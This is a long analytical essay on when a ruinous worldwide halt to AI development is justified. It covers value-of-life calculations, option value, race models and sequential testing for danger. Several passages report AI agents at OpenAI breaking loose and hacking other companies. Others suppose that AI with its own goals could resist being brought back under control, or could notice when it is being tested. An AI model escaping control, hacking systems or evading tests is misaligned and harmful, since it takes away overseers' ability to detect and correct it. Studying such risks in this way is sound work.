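Poorer people are hurt more by the same percentage cut in consumption. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, halving consumption for life is 40 percent as bad as death. The formula breaks down for even poorer people, because it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd given that billions of people live on less. Jones expects people with low consumption to be more willing to gamble on AI, and Bostrom makes the same point about the old and the sick. A worldwide halt would therefore need to protect people who cannot afford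 it, which would lower C.

Governments can also use the $10 million that US regulators already place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. If a catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening over the next 20 years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that avoiding even small risks of extinction is worth at least 10 percent of consumption a year.

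On the same valuation, a halt that cost a whole year's GDP would be worthwhile if it removed one percentage point of risk. This treats every dollar lost as equally painful, which is reasonable for small losses but understates the harm of large ones. Governments also spend less than this calculation would justify. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid-19. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, but the country gave up less than $4,000 per person. Either the country did too little or its official value of a life is higher than people will pay in a crisis.

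Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. In their main example, a ten-year programme costs less than $400 billion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill every American, the programme would save about 330,000 expected lives, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. They think heavy sacrifices for the sake of the far future would be unacceptable in a democracy. Their argument therefore supports a ruinous halt only if the reduction in risk to people alive today justifies the cost to them.

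### Deaths from lost income

Opponents of a ruinous halt can also argue that it would cause deaths by making people poorer. Risk-risk analysis compares the deaths a measure prevents with the deaths it causes, including those that occur because people with less money spend less on health and safety. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1999 that one additional death follows from about $15 million of lost income in the United States. At that rate, a halt that cost $100,000 per person, about a year's GDP per person, would kill roughly 0.7 percent of the population. If the alternative is extinction, a halt that reduces the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points would prevent more deaths than it causes. Prices have about doubled since the estimate, so adjusting for inflation would halve both figures.

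The estimate is uncertain. Poor health lowers income, just as low income harms health, so a simple comparison of rich and poor people overstates the effect. But a collapse that cut off food or medicine could kill far more people than an ordinary loss of income, and in poor countries a smaller loss may be enough to cause a death. Adding the deaths to C in full would also count some of the harm twice, because people already consider the health care and safety their income buys when they say how much they value it.

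The table compares the results, assuming that a halt always works.

| Who or what is counted | Risk needed to justify the halt | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: growth, γ just above 1 | 35% | Extra consumption loses value slowly |
| Jones: growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | Extra consumption loses value quickly |
| Jones: growth and longer lives, γ = 3 | 26.5% | AI halves the death rate |
| Bostrom: people now alive, no discounting | 97% | Success brings 1,400 years of life, and the halt is permanent |
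| Bostrom: people now alive, 3% discounting | 44% | Distant years count for less |
| Half of an average American's consumption, for life | 17% | γ = 2 |
| A year's GDP, with lives at $10 million | Up to 1% | Large and small losses hurt in proportion |
| A year's GDP, counting only deaths | 0.7% | One death per $15 million of lost income |
| All future generations | Almost zero | The halt is certain to be temporary |

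### When there is more than one catastrophe to prevent

Every figure in the table treats AI as the only danger. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can lead to the wrong decision when the costs are large. Their catastrophes destroy part of everyone's consumption, and society can remove each one by giving up a fixed share of its consumption forever. If γ = 2, let w be the largest share society would give up to remove a danger and t the share it would actually cost. The benefit is then B = w/(1 − w), the cost is K = t/(1 − t), and the best set of dangers to remove is the one with the highest value of

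(1 + the sum of the B's) / (the product of the (1 + K)'s).

For example, suppose society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a permanent halt would cost 30 percent. Suppose it would also give up 30 percent to prevent a severe pandemic, and prevention would cost 25 percent. Each measure is worth its cost when considered alone. But the formula gives 1.17 for the halt alone, 1.07 for pandemic prevention alone and 1.10 for both, so society should choose only the halt. Once the AI danger has gone, people expect to be richer, and they will give up only about 20 percent of their present consumption to protect that future wealth from a pandemic, which is less than the 25 percent that prevention would cost.

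The order of decisions also matters. If the government pays for pandemic prevention first, the halt still passes its test, because 1.10 is better than 1.07. The country then has both measures and is worse off than if it had paid only for the halt. The problem disappears when costs are small, so governments can decide on ordinary safety programmes one at a time.

Other risks of human extinction reduce the value of halting AI. If there is a 10 percent chance that a pandemic will wipe out humanity whether or not AI is halted, a successful halt saves 10 percent less in expectation. Reducing the pandemic risk makes the halt more valuable, so a government needs to know what it will do about other dangers before it can work out how likely an AI catastrophe must be to justify a ruinous halt.

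## Does halting or continuing keep more options open?

A break-even probability is calculated as if the choice were final. But an official who lets AI continue this year can still halt it next year, and one who halts it now may be able to lift the halt later. If better evidence arrives, the choice that is easier to undo has extra value. Economists first measured this value for wild land. Applying their method to AI is harder because people disagree about which choice would be impossible to undo.

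### The value of leaving a valley wild

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider a planner who can develop a wild area now or leave it alone. Development permanently destroys the area, but a planner who preserves it can still develop it later.

Suppose a dam in a valley would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The wild valley brings nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 30 percent chance that it is worth 50, perhaps because biologists find a valuable plant there, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Building the dam now brings 20 in total, while leaving the valley wild throughout brings 15 on average. If the planner will learn the valley's value before the second period begins, a third plan is better than both on average. The planner can preserve the valley for now and build the dam in the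 second period only if the valley turns out to be worth nothing. This plan brings 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 on average.

Quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open when better information will arrive before the choice has to be made. *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Michael Hanemann, 1989) defines it precisely as the gain from using the new information, given that the planner has preserved the area. In the example it is 7, which is 22 with the information minus 15 without it. Building now brings no such gain, because nothing the planner learns afterwards can restore the valley. The planner in the example cares only about averages, so the result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

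Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in 1974 and named it the irreversibility effect, meaning that expecting to learn more favours the choice that is easier to undo. He also showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

People who want to halt AI can argue that a catastrophe would be irreversible, like flooding a valley, while a halt would keep options open, like preserving the valley. The comparison is imperfect because continuing for another year does not make a catastrophe certain, and a halt next year might still work. A halt may also be difficult to lift.

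### When the irreversibility effect fails

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a planner either develops a piece of land or does not, and the prospect of better information favors waiting. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that this effect can fail when the decision-maker also chooses how much to do. Depending on the shape of the payoffs, someone who expects better information may sensibly take a larger irreversible step today. For example, officials who expect good evidence soon, and who could then slow AI development sharply, might allow more of it in the meantime.

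Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich explained when this happens in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000). In their model, people consume something today that may cause damage later, as burning fossil fuels does. The prospect of better science gives them a reason to hold back, since they can consume more later if the danger proves small. It also means that they will manage the future risk better, which makes a sacrifice today less necessary. Without a hard limit on reversing earlier consumption, the reason to hold back wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. (Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone save.)

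For the standard utility functions that Jones used, relative prudence is γ + 1 and relative risk aversion is γ. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion (γ + 1 > 2γ) only when γ is below 1, the range that Jones argued against. So a general appeal to learning cannot justify slowing AI a little. The result is clearer for an all-or-nothing choice such as a full halt, but it depends on how much is lost by halting, how quickly the recovery window closes and where the evidence comes from.

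### Halting now or halting next year

Suppose that everyone will know next year whether the systems are dangerous. A full halt ordered now works with probability q and costs C, and for the moment assume that nobody can lift it. A halt ordered next year works with probability q′. An official who waits loses nothing if the systems turn out to be safe. If they turn out to be dangerous, the official halts them then, which brings an average loss of C + (1 − q′)L. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p[C + (1 − q′)L], compared with C + (1 − q)pL for halting now. Halting now is better when

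p / (1 − p) > C / ((q − q′)L).

The left-hand side is the odds that the systems are dangerous. Waiting avoids a loss of C if they are safe, but lowers the chance of preventing L by q − q′ if they are dangerous. The table gives the resulting thresholds for q = 0.9.

| Chance that a halt works next year | Halt now if p exceeds, with L = 1,000C | Halt now if p exceeds, with L = 100C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | always wait | always wait |
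| 0.89 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| No learning and only one chance to choose | 0.11% | 1.1% |

When L is 1,000 times C, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the threshold about ninefold, from 0.11 percent to 1 percent. If waiting loses nothing, the official should always wait, however bad the catastrophe would be.

The figure for next year must also account for the chance that dangerous systems cause a catastrophe during the wait. If that chance were 4 percent and a halt otherwise worked as well as before, q′ would be 0.9 × 0.96, or 0.864, and the threshold would be 2.7 percent.

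The strongest argument for waiting to regulate is that it keeps options open. Robert Pindyck explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that firms cannot recover money spent complying with a rule, so a government that waits for evidence may avoid wasting it. But pollution that builds up during the delay may be impossible to remove, so acting early also preserves an option. In the example, with L at 1,000C and p at 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 1.5C for halting at once and 1.0C for waiting, so the ability to halt next year is worth about 0.5C. When p is 5 percent, the expected loss is 6C for halting at once and 10C for waiting. The option to wait therefore justifies delay only while the danger is fairly unlikely or the recovery window is closing slowly.

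Advocates disagree about how quickly the option to pause is closing. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives two reasons people offer for waiting until AI reaches human level, which are that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI will help with safety research. In the formula, the first reason means that q′ is close to q, and the second means that q′ may even be higher. Dickens wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks a later one would be harder to carry out, which would make q′ lower than q.

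Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also worries about security. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises his views. Christiano thinks that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed its deployment, there is a good chance that someone would steal the systems or that they would leak. Either would also lower q′. He sees a one-in-three chance that systems able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, which would make a year a long time to wait.

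### A halt that officials can lift

The 1 percent threshold assumes that a false alarm costs the whole of C. Suppose instead that officials can halt AI for one year at a cost of 0.1C, and lift the halt if the evidence shows that the systems are safe. If the systems are dangerous, the halt continues and its total cost reaches C, the same as for a halt ordered a year later. The only difference in cost is the 0.1C lost when the systems are safe, so halting now is better when

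p / (1 − p) > 0.1C / ((q − q′)L).

If L is 1,000C and the fall is from 0.9 to 0.8, the threshold is 0.1 percent, slightly below the 0.11 percent for a one-time choice. Such a halt is like preserving the valley, because it gives up a little now and leaves both choices open.

The result depends on evidence continuing to arrive during the halt. If each year of halting had a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth, the halt would last two years on average and the threshold would double to 0.2 percent. If officials learned nothing during the halt, they would lose 0.1C and face the same choice a year later. They would then be choosing between a lasting halt and continuing to learn while AI runs, and the threshold for the lasting halt would be 1 percent again.

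### Whether people learn about the dangers during a halt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, without expanding its use. Under this assumption, called learning by waiting, they find that society should adopt a technology like AI gradually.

They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, and η the chance that a sector is then stuck. A sector should switch when

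its gain from the new technology this year > μ × λ × η × its lasting loss if it is stuck.

The hazard rate of the disaster is μλ. While no disaster happens, μ falls, because the lack of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disaster shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) after t years. If μ starts at 10 percent and λ is 0.2 a year, μ falls to 3.9 percent after five years and 1.5 percent after ten. If η is one half, a sector should switch at the start only if its lasting loss would be less than 100 times its yearly gain, and after ten years only if the loss would be less than about 675 times the gain. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that, under reasonable conditions, adoption speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

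"Regulating Transformative Technologies" (Acemoglu and Lensman) finds that a faster-improving technology can be a reason for slower adoption. In its model, the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. The technology's growing advantage over the old one can outweigh these reasons for delay at first, but not in the long run. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it may help to ban the new technology where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

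In this model, however, the disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology's dangers by developing or using more of it.

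In Gans's model a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that the planner notices the harm in the first period equals the share of AI adopted, so full adoption reveals the truth and no adoption reveals nothing. If the planner can reverse adoption, it is best either to adopt fully at once or not to adopt at all. Full adoption is better when the probability of harm is below

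(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign, and the conclusion is the same.) Let b be 1, d be 4 and δ be 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. With learning, the limit is almost 39 percent, because a planner who expects a loss in the first period may accept it in order to find out whether the second will be profitable.

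When adoption is irreversible, the planner again has a reason to be cautious. With the same numbers, Gans's payoffs imply that the planner should adopt the technology fully at once only if the probability of harm is below 15 percent. If the probability is 20 percent, the planner should adopt 69 percent of the technology in the first period, and if it is 25 percent, half. At 28 percent, a planner who could not learn would adopt nothing, but one who can learn should still adopt about 40 percent. Learning can therefore make a planner more or less cautious, even when adoption is irreversible.

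Neither model describes a catastrophe well. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his planner survives the first sign of damage and can react to it. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also carries on after the disaster. But adoption is a poor way to learn about a danger whose first sign is human extinction. Learning by doing can still help, because dangerous systems may misbehave in smaller ways first. Researchers can learn from such behaviour before the public uses a system, as they did from the Hugging Face breach.

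The type of halt affects how much people learn. If officials halt only deployment, developers can still test their newest models. If officials halt training, researchers can still study existing models but get no evidence about the more capable ones that would have followed. A full halt stops even safety tests, unless the order exempts them. The most effective halt may therefore produce the least evidence about when to lift it. Exempting closely guarded tests would lower the threshold for halting but add some risk.

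Evidence may also fail to arrive if AI continues. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that risk assessment and governance would probably notice the danger too late on a rapid path. Let r be the chance that a year of waiting reveals the danger when the systems are dangerous. A delayed halt then works with probability rq′, because officials order it only if they see the danger. If r is one half, the gap in the chance of success between halting now and waiting widens from 0.1 to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With L at 1,000C, the threshold for a lasting halt drops from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. A warning system that can miss the danger therefore weakens the case for waiting, even if it never raises a false alarm.

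### Would AI development restart after a pause?

The low threshold for a temporary halt assumes that officials could lift it and that development would then resume. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that this is unlikely. It attributes AI progress to long-run improvement in computer chips and a rapid rise in investment. Because investment depends on momentum and market mood, the post argues, "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period with little money for AI. It also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

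Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wants dangerous AI stopped soon, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people probably won't forget about a technology if it is so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares people who worry about this to someone who is on fire and refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks it odd to take large risks now to prevent later generations from choosing differently.

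A collapse in investment could delay AI by years, but it is weak evidence that development would stop permanently. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving, making it cheaper to restart, and developers would still have their saved weights. Laws are a more plausible cause of a permanent stop. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite legal bans. He puts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, among those soon lifted. He considers an indefinite pause on AI "somewhat plausible" and much worse than a brief one. Some supporters of a global pause expect it to end when there is broad agreement that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking. But if lifting the pause requires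 broad agreement, a minority might be able to keep it in place.

How much this matters depends on how bad a permanent halt would be. Suppose a one-year halt has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, and the loss from a permanent halt is C. The threshold rises from 0.1 percent to only 0.19 percent, and even a 50 percent chance raises it to only 0.55 percent. If a permanent halt is instead half as bad as the catastrophe, which is closer to wolajacy's view, a 1 percent chance of permanence raises the threshold to 4.9 percent, and a 10 percent chance raises it to 33 percent. Someone who shares Grace's estimate of the chance could still reject a temporary halt if they thought the loss would be that great. But a "permanent" ban differs from extinction because later generations could repeal it. The estimated loss should include the benefits missed before repeal, such as the lives AI would have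 saved. It should include the full loss of the future only if the ban is never repealed.

Officials and companies can also reduce the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops its capability research but resumes training if others do not pause in response. The company moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, so it keeps much of its ability to restart. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. A law with an expiry date would be simpler, but it may expire before the evidence is available.

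### The option to wait in a race

Waiting has value only if the decision-maker can still choose afterwards, and a rival that deploys first removes that choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the loss that each state suffers if it is not. Suppose that the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first, the leader, expects

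πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other, the follower, expects

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

For example, let π be 0.9, I be 1 and D be 100. A state that fears its rival will deploy first deploys once V passes 1.1, although it expects a loss from deploying until V reaches 12.2. If V is 5, the leader expects −6.5 and the follower expects −10, so each state prefers to lead. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 23.3. If D rises to 1,000, a state that fears its rival still deploys once V passes 1.1, but the planner would wait until V reached 223.3. Tan calls the range in which states deploy at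 an expected loss the "suicide region", which widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Better evidence has little effect on such a race. The states deploy at the same point even if they learn that the catastrophe would be ten times worse. If they learn that π is 0.45 instead of 0.9, the trigger rises only from 1.1 to 2.2. A state's beliefs about its rival can make the race worse. If one state puts its own chance of success at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent, it gains an extra 0.05D by deploying first. With D at 100, that is five times the cost of deployment. Because this gain grows with D, the state that fears the catastrophe most may race the hardest.

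The weakness in Tan's argument is that it compares only leading and following. If neither state deploys, both get zero, which is better than −6.5 or −10. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because he is modelling a race already under way. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The cancellation therefore explains why a state that no longer expects its rival to hold back sees no value in waiting, but it does not prove that states cannot halt together.

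Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and suggests measures that would. One is to make each state deposit money that it loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. To match the planner's choice, the deposit would have to be twice D. He admits that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. Another is to share the benefits of a safe AGI. With D at 100, the follower would need about 48 percent of them before the leader waited as long as the planner would. Monitoring could help while it showed that the rival was far from deployment, because a state could then wait without fear of losing. If monitoring showed that the rival was close, it might set off a final rush to deploy.

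## When should one stop if evidence arrives while the chance to recover shrinks?

The choice between halting now and halting next year was simple because everyone would know the truth by then. In practice, officials get a stream of test results and incident reports, any of which may be misleading. After each one, they must decide whether to halt or wait for the next. Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem.

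### Updating on a monthly test

Suppose a laboratory tests the most advanced AI systems every month. The test raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the systems are dangerous and 5 percent of the time if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and each month without an alarm multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Officials start with a 2 percent probability of danger, or odds of 2 to 98. One alarm raises the odds to 32 to 98, a probability of about 25 percent. The table gives the probability after other results. Its last column applies the earlier rule for waiting, assuming that L is 100 times C and that next month's news will settle the question.

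| Results so far | Probability of danger | Halt now if a month's wait lowers the halt's chance of working by more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 49 points |
| One quiet month | 0.4% | always wait |
| One alarm | 25% | 3 points |
| One alarm, one quiet month | 6.4% | 15 points |
| Two independent alarms | 84% | 0.2 points |

Halting at the first alarm would stop a safe system about three-quarters of the time, but it would still be worthwhile if waiting a month lowered the chance of success from 0.9 to below about 0.87.

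The 3-point figure makes waiting look better than it is, because real tests are not conclusive. If an alarm had sounded and officials had one more test before a final decision, they would gain nothing by waiting for it, because they would halt whatever the result. Even a quiet result would lower the probability only to 6.4 percent, well above the break-even probability of 1.1 percent.

### Wald's two boundaries

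Sequential analysis, the theory of tests that end when the evidence is strong enough, is usually traced to the statistician Abraham Wald (*Grab It Before It's Gone*, 2025). In Wald's test, the investigator multiplies the factors from each result, such as 16 for an alarm and 0.21 for a quiet month. The test ends with a verdict of "dangerous" if the product reaches an upper boundary and "safe" if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, the investigator takes another observation.

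The boundaries depend on the error rates the investigator will tolerate. If α is the chance of declaring safe systems dangerous and β the chance of declaring dangerous systems safe, the upper boundary is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower one β/(1 − α). With both error rates set at 1 percent, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99. Alarms in both of the first two months give a product of 256, which ends the test. Three quiet months at the start give 0.009, which also ends it. If the systems are dangerous, the test has a 64 percent chance of ending after two months. If they are safe, it has an 86 percent chance of ending after three.

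An error rate of 1 percent does not make a verdict 99 percent likely to be right. If officials initially put the probability of danger at 2 percent and the product of the likelihood ratios were exactly 99, the probability would rise to only 67 percent. Wald's test also does not account for the consequences of each error, although an investigator can include them by choosing the boundaries to minimise expected loss.

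In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The test's stopping boundaries stay fixed because the harm from waiting for one more observation, and the information it is expected to provide, don't change over time. This condition no longer holds when the chance to recover shrinks.

### How a deadline changes the evidence needed

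Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, add a deadline that arrives at an unknown time. Their model assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, a small loss to each period of delay and a penalty for missing the deadline. For a large class of deadlines, they prove that the two stopping boundaries move towards each other as time passes and eventually meet, so the decision-maker should require less evidence later than early on.

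The proof compares the loss from stopping with the loss from taking one more observation. The loss from stopping depends on the current probability and the time already spent. The loss from continuing also depends on the chance that the deadline arrives first, which grows over time. The range of probabilities in which another observation is worthwhile therefore shrinks.

Their boundaries meet at 50 percent because both errors are equally bad. In the running example, the threshold for a halt falls to 1.1 percent instead. Suppose a halt works with probability 0.9 until a known date and never afterwards, and waiting until that date does no harm. Officials should then halt early only if no results from the remaining tests could change their minds.

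| Tests left before the window closes | Halt now if the probability of danger is at least |
|---|---|
| 4 | 85% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 0 | 1.1% |

With one test left, a month without an alarm would lower a probability of 5.1 percent to exactly 1.1 percent. Officials who have seen one alarm and put the probability at 25 percent should wait if three tests remain and halt if only two are left.

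A known deadline can also justify waiting until the last moment. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers tests that earn the same reward for detecting an effect at any time before a fixed deadline. When the data follow a bell curve, the best test never reaches a result early, because the remaining data could always overturn it. But nobody knows when the recovery window for AI will close. Frazier and Yu found that greater uncertainty about the deadline should make people decide sooner, since the deadline may arrive at almost any time.

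Suppose the window has the same chance of closing each month, and that officials would notice if it closed. With the test in the example, they should halt when the probability reaches about 44 percent if the monthly chance is 1 percent, 14 percent if it is 5 percent, and 7.5 percent if it is 10 percent. One alarm is enough to justify halting when the monthly chance is 5 percent, but not when it is 1 percent. Each threshold stays constant over time and would fall only if the monthly chance rose. Frazier and Yu's proof assumes that the monthly chance never falls.

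Beliefs about AI may not fit that assumption. Someone might think that automated AI research will either end the chance to recover in 2027 or make little difference for a decade. If recovery were still possible after 2027, that person should demand stronger evidence for halting in 2028 than before.

When Frazier and Yu raised the penalty for missing the deadline from 2 to 1,000 in their simulations, the boundaries moved earlier by an amount that grew only with the logarithm of the penalty. A worse catastrophe therefore calls for an earlier decision, but making L five times larger does not make the decision five times as urgent.

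People require less evidence as time runs out, but they don't adjust in the best way. In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), participants had to judge which way a canoe was moving within a limited time. The best strategy was to keep the evidence threshold constant for most of each trial and then lower it rapidly. Most participants also lowered their threshold, but in a different pattern.

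### Dangers that begin later

Wald's test assumes that the systems are either dangerous or safe from the start and never change. That suits a single finished model, but companies release new models every few months, and a later model in a safe series can be dangerous. After twelve quiet months, the updating example puts the probability of danger at about one in six billion. Another alarm would raise it only to one in 400 million, so officials who trusted the calculation would ignore it. They would respond least to alarms that came after a long quiet period.

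Quickest change detection avoids this mistake by assuming that the danger may start at any time. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved one version of the problem in the early 1960s. Each month, the investigator raises the probability of danger to allow for the chance that it has just begun, then updates that probability on the test result. Shiryaev proved that acting as soon as the probability passes a fixed level gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

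If safe systems have a 1 percent chance of becoming dangerous each month, the probability of danger never falls below about 0.3 percent, however many months pass without an alarm. One alarm after a long quiet period raises it to 17 percent, and a second alarm the next month raises it to 78 percent.

Ewan Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM), published in 1954, does not require an estimate of when the danger will begin. The investigator keeps a running score, adding 2.8 for an alarm and subtracting 1.6 for a quiet month (the logarithms of 16 and 0.21). The score never goes below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset later alarms. Officials act when the score reaches a level they have chosen.

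At a level of 2.5, one alarm is enough. The officials would order a needless halt every 20 months on average and would take an average of 1.25 months to catch a real danger. At a level of 5, they would need two alarms in a row or a longer run of months with and without alarms. Needless halts would be more than 30 years apart on average, but catching a real danger would take about 2.8 months.

The better level depends on how quickly the recovery window closes. If danger has a 1 percent chance of beginning each month, it takes 100 months to arrive on average. In that time, the lower level causes about five false alarms, which cost 5C if officials lift each halt once it has cost C. The higher level avoids almost all of them but adds a month and a half of delay. If each month of delay lowers the halt's chance of working by 3 percentage points and L is 100C, the extra delay costs about 4.6C, so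 the two levels are almost equally good. If officials could lift a halt quickly enough that a false alarm cost only 0.1C, the lower level would be much better.

### Reaction time against time left

These calculations treat a halt as something that happens on the day officials order it. Timothy Lenton and colleagues, climate scientists writing in *Nature* in 2019, made the delay explicit in *Climate tipping points — too risky to bet against*. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself. They measure an emergency as

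probability × damage × (τ / T),

where τ is the time society needs to react to an alert and T is the time left to prevent the bad outcome. If τ is greater than T, society has lost control, even if nothing terrible has happened yet. They argued that T might already be close to zero for some tipping points, whereas bringing net greenhouse gas emissions to zero would take 30 years at best.

For AI, τ includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Suppose the window will close in three months and a halt takes one month. Officials can then act on two monthly tests. If the systems are dangerous, the chance of at least one alarm in time is 96 percent, and the chance of two is 64 percent. If a halt takes two months, officials can act on only one test. The chance of an alarm in time falls to 80 percent, and anyone who insists on two alarms will act too late.

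The attack on Hugging Face suggests that noticing a problem can take longer than the other steps in stopping an AI. In their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who are critics of the industry, say that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacked other companies in July. The full extent of the problem became public only in August. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. On that timeline, noticing took about two months.

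A decision to halt AI could come quickly, because so few people control the leading companies and governments. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development if they agreed to. But reaching that agreement may take longer than any technical step.

The ratio has a practical advantage over the stopping rules, since society can shorten τ before it knows T. Better monitoring and prepared orders raise the chance that a later halt works, which makes waiting safer. The ratio's weakness is that T is a guess. Forecasts of the time left shortened in November 2026 after METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI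 takeover in the next 6-12 months". If the window closed that soon and noticing and halting took three months, only three to nine monthly tests would come in time to be useful.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (*Nature*, 2021) that warming can exceed a tipping point's threshold for a while without causing a collapse, if it falls back quickly enough. They used simple models in which a part of the climate behaves like a ball resting in a hollow. Warming past the threshold flattens the hollow, and the ball starts to roll away. If temperatures fall before it has gone far, the hollow reappears and the ball rolls back.

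The time available depends on how fast the system changes. An ice sheet or the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation changes slowly, so it can tolerate a longer overshoot than the Amazon rainforest can. For a given system, the largest safe overshoot falls with the square of the time spent above the threshold, so doubling that time cuts it to about a quarter.

The OpenAI agents' escape resembles a short overshoot, because their developer lost control of them for a time and then regained it. Some processes that could end the chance to recover from a failure of AI control are slow, such as growing economic dependence, and officials might still reverse them years after crossing a danger level. A system that copies itself to other computers could leave officials only hours to act.

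There are two reasons not to rely on recovery. Climate recovery requires temperatures to fall, whereas a halt to AI training only keeps capabilities where they are, so officials would also have to take systems offline. An AI system with goals of its own might also resist attempts to regain control, whereas the climate does not resist emissions cuts.

### Repeated alarms and systems that notice tests

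Two alarms bring the probability to 84 percent only if they are independent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the second alarm merely repeats the first, because both come from the same flaw in the test, the probability is only 36 percent. More incidents would add little evidence if they shared that flaw.

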